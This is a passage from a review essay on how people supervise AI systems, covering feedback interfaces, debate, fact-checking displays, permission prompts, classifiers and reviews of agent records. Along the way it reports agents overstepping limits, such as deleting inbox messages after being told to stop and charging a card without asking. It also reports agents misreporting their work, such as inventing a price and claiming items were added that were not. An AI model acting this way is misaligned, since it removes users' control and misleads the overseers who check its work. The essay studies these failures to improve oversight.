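| Taught a rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Taught a rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The control groups' feedback already matched regret more closely than score so far, which left less room to steer people towards regret. Teaching worked in the game where people learned the rule, but in a new game set in space it still worked only for score so far. The people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to do the calculation, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. They suggest teaching regret as an intuition rather than a calculation.

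For the rewording, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about decision-making. Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. They also tried rewording in a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. A lucky exit can make a bad decision turn out well, so the researchers could separate regret from a third standard, which counts the prospects that a route actually leads to. They meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards this third standard, but it shifted choices significantly towards regret instead.

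Some of these effects are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the tests treat each choice as independent, but each person made about 50. If the correlation between choices by the same person is just 0.05, the 450 choices in each rewording group carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference would be around 12 percentage points, larger than the 10-point effect.

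In the teaching experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used comprehension and attention checks to exclude people, removing 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret.

### Measuring preferences or creating them

One objection is that an interface that changes people's answers may be creating preferences instead of measuring them. If people learn a rule and then apply it, a developer who trains on their choices might only recover that rule. The teaching experiment is especially open to this objection because it also changed the question. It asked people who had learned about score so far to say which path had the highest score so far instead of which path they preferred, so they could answer by arithmetic.

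Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. In the delivery game this is a good answer. A person who picks B by score and a person who picks A by regret can place the same values on moves, coins and arriving. An algorithm that knows which standard each person used can work back to those values from either choice. It will get them wrong if it assumes the wrong standard, or if annotators each choose their own. A vague question lets each annotator decide what "better" means, so it isn't neutral either.

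They also considered whether the interventions had just taught people the game's scoring more thoroughly. If so, they argue, the group that understood the scoring best should have fitted both standards best. Instead, each group fitted the standard it had been steered towards. This rules out one alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that people would stand by their answers.

There is some evidence that they wouldn't always. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the people they had taught how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for score so far. People followed the score-so-far rule fairly consistently despite having doubts about it. This would do harm if the developer treated their choices as judgments about how the vehicle should drive, but not if the developer treated them as reports of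 the score.

The reply is weaker outside the game. The researchers taught participants the values, so the researchers knew what the choices should reveal. Annotators judging the tact of a chat answer have no such scoring rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite work that treats annotators' answers as survey responses, shaped by the survey, rather than as measurements of a stable preference. If preferences are constructed this way, there may be no fixed value for the interface to leave unchanged.

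For future work, they suggest that developers could rely less on a single standard by deliberately collecting answers to both questions and labeling which question each answer addresses. In their lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, regret shows that buying a ticket was a poor decision, and a system needs to learn both.

Researchers could also test for shaping directly. Participants in the taught groups judged six practice pairs before they learned the rule. A future study could show participants the same pairs again after they learn it and, where their two answers differ, ask which one they stand by.

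## Helping people judge long or unfamiliar answers

Annotators have to read the answers and notice how they differ, whatever form of feedback a developer chooses. When the answers are long, annotators may skim them or forget the first while reading the second. *DxHF* addresses this with decomposition, the principle that people often judge more accurately when they make several small judgments instead of one large one.

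### Splitting answers into claims

GPT-4 first divides each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor's career, for example, becomes four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature. GPT-4 is instructed to use only words from the original, although it sometimes adds or changes a few. Software then scores each claim's relevance, fades the less relevant ones more, and links claims with similar meanings. Annotators see the ordinary text first and press a button to open the claims, so they can skip the claims when a comparison is easy.

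The designers began with simulated annotators. For 50 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a language model scored how helpful each answer was, either as a whole or claim by claim. The simulated annotator then chose between the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes the annotator more likely to pick the higher-scoring answer, and at β = 0 the choice is random. The version with claims, ranking and links agreed with the dataset's labels most often at every β. All three versions that used claims did better than whole-text comparison when β was below 2.

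Part of this advantage may come from how the scores are calculated. The paper calls the claim-based scores averages, but its formulas add the claims' scores. Suppose text A scores 0.1 higher than text B when the model scores whole texts, and each of A's ten claims also scores 0.1 higher than its counterpart in B. With β at 1, an annotator picks A 52% of the time using whole-text scores and 73% of the time using summed claim scores, because the summed difference is 1. Larger score differences have the same effect as a larger β, so the annotator using claims would seem more accurate without having compared anything more carefully.

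### The study with 160 people

The designers then recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person saw five pairs of answers in plain text and five with DxHF, in a balanced order, and chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.029). Judgments took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

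Participants also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. After the designers excluded ratings of 5, 138 people remained, and the advantage of DxHF grew to 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). The designers conclude that DxHF helps most when people are unsure, but they did not test whether the effect differed between more and less certain people. If the exclusion removed 22 whole participants, those 22 must have averaged about 6 points less accurate with DxHF than with the other interface to fit the overall result, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. People gave their ratings after using each interface, so if DxHF made some of them more certain, the exclusion would have removed different kinds of judgment from each interface's results.

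A smaller study removed one feature at a time. Thirty-six new participants judged three pairs with each of three versions:

| Version | Usefulness (1–5) | Accuracy | Correct judgments out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% | 72 |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% | 71 |
| Without relevance shading | 3.81 | 63% | 68 |

Usefulness ratings differed significantly, but the accuracy figures are only one and four judgments apart, so they are very little evidence of which feature matters. Every version displayed claims, so the study could not show whether claims help by themselves or whether links would help with ordinary text.

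Several participants preferred DxHF for complicated questions and plain text for simple ones. One participant warned that analysing an answer in pieces can mislead someone who has not read the whole answer. The designers agree that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style.

### What the extra 18 seconds buy

The designers leave it to practitioners to decide whether the added accuracy is worth the time. The earlier formula for random label errors gives a rough answer, although the *DxHF* paper does not make this calculation. If annotators have accuracy a, the number of labels a developer needs is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)²:

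- plain text: 1/(2 × 0.616 − 1)² = 18.6
- DxHF: 1/(2 × 0.663 − 1)² = 9.4

A label collected with DxHF therefore provides about twice as much information as one collected with plain text. If a plain-text judgment takes t seconds, getting the information in one DxHF label takes 1.97t seconds with plain text and t + 18 seconds with DxHF. DxHF is faster when t is more than about 19 seconds. Every answer in the study had at least five sentences, so most people would need longer than that just to read a pair. If a plain-text judgment takes a minute, DxHF cuts the total time by about a third, from 118 seconds to 78.

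This assumes that annotators' pay depends only on time, that the calls to GPT-4 cost nothing and that every pair has the same error rate. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, since a p-value of 0.029 is compatible with anything from about half a percentage point to 9 points. If the gain were half a point, DxHF would save money only on judgments that take more than three minutes in plain text.

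The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are random. Errors on work that is hard to supervise are likely to be systematic, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, and extra labels do not correct systematic errors. DxHF might correct some of them by putting a false claim on its own line, where annotators are less likely to overlook it. But if the relevance model greys out a claim that matters, it pushes every annotator towards the same mistake. The study's average accuracy combines both effects.

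### Judging what one does not know

The DxHF study excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. Splitting an answer into claims is little help to someone who can't tell whether the claims are true. AI systems may also make mistakes that people do not expect. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

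To study such judgments, researchers need participants who lack some knowledge and a way to check whether those participants judged correctly. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that provides both, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then assess the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3, whose training text included much medical research along with outdated and false claims.

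*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version tried at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

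| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts (exams) or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the assistant did better together than either did alone, largely because people learned how to question it. Participants on the exam task used a button that cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation, so they could ask about each option separately as a true-or-false question. Inconsistent replies would reveal a weak answer. Participants reading stories asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

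Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn when to trust the assistant. Someone supervising a system on a problem that nobody has solved would have no such feedback. Each task also had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best one in each group, who had scored above 80% unaided. The assistant also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. The four remaining participants' combined confidence reached the maximum on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues do not think the method is reliable enough for high-stakes use.

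### Critiques written by a model

Participants in that study had to think of the right questions themselves, but a model can also point out possible faults without being asked. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, so a critique that finds no faults is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

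*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. The critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and for naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the person's main contribution was to reject false alarms.

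### Debates with human judges

A critique gives the judge one side of an argument, and debate adds an opponent. Irving and Askell wanted to test debate with human debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested it with AI debaters and human judges. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 across five experiments. They removed people who failed an attention check or rushed, and some others so that each experiment had similar numbers of people with true and false initial beliefs.

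The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, pictures of black holes, and planets around other stars. Participants first said whether they believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose again.

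In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of the 92 participants chose the correct statement before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which defended an assigned statement whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

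The debates improved people's answers, but accuracy stayed low. After the debates, 53 out of 92 answers were right, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Most of the gain came from the 45 participants who began with a false general belief, and their accuracy rose only from 20% to 44%. The debate group started 10 percentage points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead, but with groups of this size a 9-point gap could be chance.

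After the debate, another 89 people answered a different question on the same general topic. After reading about the 1970s policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. They answered the first question correctly 50.6% of the time and the second 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because this group finished about level with the main debate group. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

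Combining several judges seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. In a separate experiment, discussing the question in a chat room after reading the debate barely changed people's accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Collecting separate votes would also be simpler for a developer than arranging a discussion.

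These questions were also easier to settle than many that an overseer would face. For example, a debater who mentions that Concorde carried passengers has nearly settled whether supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions needed no long chains of reasoning. No outside expert checked the statements.

### Debates with AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported a more favourable result, but all its judges were language models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and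 made no significant difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's points without checking them. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from that of general ability.

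AI judges vary in how they respond to debates, so they are an unreliable substitute for people. On the questions used by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models also started with far more knowledge of the topics than the human participants.

With AI judges, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because a single critique provided most of the benefit. If this also held for people, a human judge could read one critique instead of a whole debate, and the time saved could go to a second judge. An interface comparison could test this by giving some people only the critique and others the full exchange.

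### Which kinds of help people should see

Critiques and debates both present arguments about whether an answer is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked whether people judge answers better with arguments, verdicts or just evidence. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, each with a trusted label for whether it was accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as the fact-checker's confidence.

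The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But people did better on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the fact-checker's runs agreed, scoring 71.3% to the fact-checker's 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total.

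In the next experiments, nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output while they rated uncertain sentences, and a tenth group had no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table compares results for seven of the nine displays with those for no help on the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
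| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change | More accurate |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear change |
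| Two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Of the displays, only search results with quoted evidence raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, the highest figure for any display. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. This over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, occurred even though the display had warned them that the verdict could be incorrect.

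People can check a quotation for themselves, as the story readers in the study by Bowman and colleagues did when they asked for passages. A quotation may support the right answer even when the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues classified sentences only by the final verdict, so they could not tell how often this happened. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent. Unaided people averaged 71.3% when the verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong, which implies about 67% overall, not the reported 69.3%. The benefit of evidence when the verdict was right may therefore be smaller than the reported 8 points.

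The display with two opposing sets of reasoning resembles a short debate, but it did not help the raters. This result is compatible with that of Carro and colleagues, whose debaters could answer each other and whose participants were not allowed to look anything up. The raters at Google DeepMind could search the web, so they had less need for a debater to supply facts.

The best display also depends on how often the AI system is right. Showing the reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the verdict was right. On the 280 uncertain sentences, where the fact-checker was right about 60% of the time, a 23-point loss when it was wrong would cancel that gain. On all 1,918 sentences, where it was right 87.7% of the time, the 15-point gain would outweigh any possible loss. A designer who tested the display on ordinary sentences could therefore find that verdicts help,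 and then use them on the difficult sentences where they do harm.

### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. Dividing the work between the fact-checker and these raters was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% with the unaided raters from the first experiment. The researchers attribute the improvement to the evidence, but the two sets of ratings were collected at different times, and many of the later raters may have had more practice.

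A third round of experiments shows how much practice can matter. Individual raters working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Dividing the work with unaided raters now gave 90.3%, which accounts for about half of the improvement that Jain and colleagues had credited to the evidence. The evidence display no longer improved ratings of the uncertain sentences (p = .647), and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly worse (p = .004).

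A company that employs the same annotators for months could therefore choose a display based on a short study and later find that it no longer helps them. The company would be able to detect this by keeping a small group of annotators on the plain interface for comparison. DxHF needs the same check because each participant used it for only five comparisons.

### Comparing teams with AI alone

Most attempts to combine people and AI systems do worse than this division of labour. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems working together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place. Judging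 an answer is a decision, so these results are discouraging for AI-assisted annotation.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with an AI system works better when the people alone outperform the system alone. People did outperform the system on the 280 uncertain sentences, but not on the full set, which helps to explain why Jain and colleagues succeeded by dividing the work first. Vaccaro and colleagues included studies only up to June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so their average is of little use for judging assistants that can search for evidence.

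In the meta-analysis, a team has to beat both the AI system alone and the unaided person, which is a higher standard than many interface studies use. The people in the study by Bowman and colleagues met it. The DxHF study had no AI-only condition, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 alone would have matched the dataset's labels more than 66.3% of the time on the same ten pairs. If it would have, a developer who only wanted more accurate labels could have used GPT-4 alone for less money.

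## Helping people supervise agents as they act

A person can check an answer slowly and still prevent harm if nobody has relied on it yet, but an agent's mistake may already have taken effect by the time someone checks it. Someone supervising an agent has to notice that something is going wrong, understand it well enough to know what to change, and intervene before the damage is done. If a supervisor notices 60% of harmful actions, understands 80% of those, and reacts in time to 70% of the ones they understand, they will prevent only about 34% of all the harmful actions (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7).

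*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on after she told it to stop. An instruction in a chat is only more text for the model, which may not follow it. A permission prompt protects the user only if separate software blocks the action until the user answers.

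Designers can choose when an agent asks the person for a decision. This choice is part of process alignment, which means agreeing on how the agent does its work.

| Design | When the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Just before every step | Too many prompts to read carefully |
| Approve a plan | Before the work starts | Choices that come up later |
| Set standing rules | Once, for many tasks | One rule can cover both wanted and unwanted actions |
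| Answer when asked | At steps that a model picks out | Steps that the model fails to pick out |
| Review a record | After the work | Too late for actions that nobody can undo |

### Approving every action

The largest figures on permission prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

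These rates alone can't establish that people click without reading, though Anthropic takes them as a sign of it. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of prompts, and someone who rejects 3% may be rejecting mostly harmless ones.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A classifier, here an AI model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

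Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything.

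Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but the rate could also have dropped because people who never read prompts get through more of them.

Suppose a developer works 20 days a month and sees 200 prompts a day, one of them harmful, in one long session. At these rates, the developer catches 17% of harmful commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, which averages 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8%. The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, software approves 150 routine actions a day and passes the other 50, which include 90% of the harmful ones, to the developer. In the other, a classifier blocks 89% of harmful actions without asking the developer.

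| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 200 | 1.6 |
| Person approves the 50 riskiest | 50 | 3.1 |
| Classifier blocks actions itself | 0 | 17.8 |

Removing three-quarters of the prompts nearly doubles the number of harmful actions the developer stops, even though two harmful actions a month never reach the developer. It also saves time, because answering 200 prompts takes almost 27 minutes a day at 8 seconds each, roughly the time participants took in Yan's experiment. But a developer who never tired would still stop only 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions, so most of the misses in this example aren't due to fatigue. A terse technical command may give people too little reason to suspect it.

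### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Users see a plan once, and it describes the work in terms of the task, so they can compare it with what they want. Many of these rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so they are evidence that people read plans but not that people spot dangerous ones.

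An agent can also go wrong while carrying out a sound plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people ask an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Looking up both prices and subtracting is a reasonable plan, but the agent often couldn't find the child's price. It then made up an estimate and continued, which nobody who approved the plan had agreed to. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

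### Standing rules

A person could avoid most approval prompts by setting rules in advance, such as never letting an agent delete anything. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 actions during a day of travel preparations.

The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested. The assistant tried to phone the airport, buy travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, announce the trip publicly, buy a lounge pass and read private messages.

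One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and referred ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

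| | Approve each action | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The assistant completed 94% of required actions when people approved each action and 97% with automated review, and Yan reports that the rate stayed high with written rules. So the people who wrote rules let the assistant take more actions that nobody had requested, without reliably saving time. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

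Few of the unrequested actions went ahead because of the rules themselves. Of the 148 that went ahead, 15 ran automatically and people approved the other 133 when asked. Participants had chosen "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. If they had answered their prompts as the people who saw every action did, they would have blocked about 61% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than that group blocked.

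Yan can't explain why they approved so much. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since they saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected already. Some also changed their minds. Before the day began, participants had said which kinds of actions the assistant should never take, and they later approved 24 of 56 actions of those kinds.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Yan assigned the first participants to conditions at random, then recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers separately to even up the groups. The result was similar among the original 94 participants, but only 16 of them had written rules, when about 31 would be expected if the three conditions were equally likely. More people may have abandoned the study when they had to write rules, which would make those who finished less comparable with the other groups. The difference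 from automated review was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Unrequested actions are not necessarily harmful, either. Among people who approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, and some may have been glad that it offered. But the rule-writers were more permissive about intrusive actions. When asked, 74% of them let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% of the people who approved each action.

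"Ask me first" was often a sensible choice because each question covered such a broad category of actions. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Narrower rules might help, such as one that allows payments under $40 for things the user has requested. Yan suggests that the software could propose such rules based on a person's repeated answers. But broad categories can't fully explain why people chose to be asked. Every attempt to access private information was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing they had requested, yet 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask me first".

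Programmers make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which let the agent run nearly anything. A rule also works only if software recognises the actions it covers. When Yan had a model sort real tools into categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

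### Asking only about some choices

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. It is designed for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch an agent work through a web page. The researchers first had four such people use an ordinary browser agent for a week, and collected 638 requests. One person asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others or their ratings. Of the requests that the agent could in principle carry out, 19% omitted necessary details and 13% had more than one suitable option.

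At each step, Morae generates questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the request, the current page and its previous actions. If it can't answer an important question, it pauses and creates a form that works with a screen reader, so the user can compare the flavours and choose one. On 256 test tasks, Morae was better at recognising when to pause than the other methods tested, including OpenAI's Operator agent. Ten blind or low-vision people then tried Morae and the alternatives. With Morae, they completed more tasks and made choices that better matched their preferences.

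Ten people is a small sample, though a result about matching preferences is more informative than a rating of the interface. Morae's questions could also lead users to check its work less carefully, as happened with people who answered an assistant's questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Pausing only when the agent is unsure also misses cases where it is sure but lacks permission. Long and Chilton's flight-booking agent charged the user's card without asking. They argue that an agent should consider its authority as well as its uncertainty when deciding whether to ask.

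Even a well-timed question protects people only if they answer it well. The model in Yan's automated review referred every unrequested action to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the eleven required ones. Prompts could be more useful if they offered more than "allow" and "deny". In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval.

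### Reviewing the record afterwards

Agents are slow, and people want to do something else while they wait. A person who comes back to a finished task has to judge the result from a record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Its usual display shows the plan, every action with an explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

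Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
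| Calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The errors were small but changed the results. In six attempts, the agent guessed the child's price for the aquarium. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

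Participants complained that the display was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three summaries of the record by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, had a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used all three summaries to judge finished tasks. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the difference may be partly because some questions were harder. People also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

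When people explained why they had accepted wrong answers, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent did one of them badly.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the reader to highlighted evidence in the full record. Green ticks marked requirements the agent had met, yellow question marks those whose status was unknown, and red crosses those it had contradicted. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used this interface for four answers and the usual display for the other four, in a balanced order.

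| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that they had rejected with the usual display.

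The rise in confidence is worrying because people use confidence to decide what to recheck. With the usual display, participants felt noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so rechecking their least certain decisions would have caught some mistakes. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so rechecking this way would have helped much less.

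An organisation could be misled in the same way. Suppose two people independently review each answer, and each misses 46% of the wrong ones, as these participants did. Both would miss about 21 of every 100 wrong answers. If reviewers became faster and more confident, a manager might reasonably decide that one review was enough, and the number of missed errors would rise from 21 to 46. The results of a pilot study that measured only speed and satisfaction would support the change.

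Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. People also over-relied on a fact-checker's verdicts in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, and a tick is a kind of verdict. A tick would deserve more trust if it were based on evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the contents of the shopping basket.

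With only 12 participants, the estimates of these differences are imprecise. The difference in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence about wrong answers is barely statistically significant. The study may also have missed a real difference in accuracy, because participants could use the web freely and many repeated the task themselves, which few people would take the trouble to do at work.

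### Supervising thousands of agents

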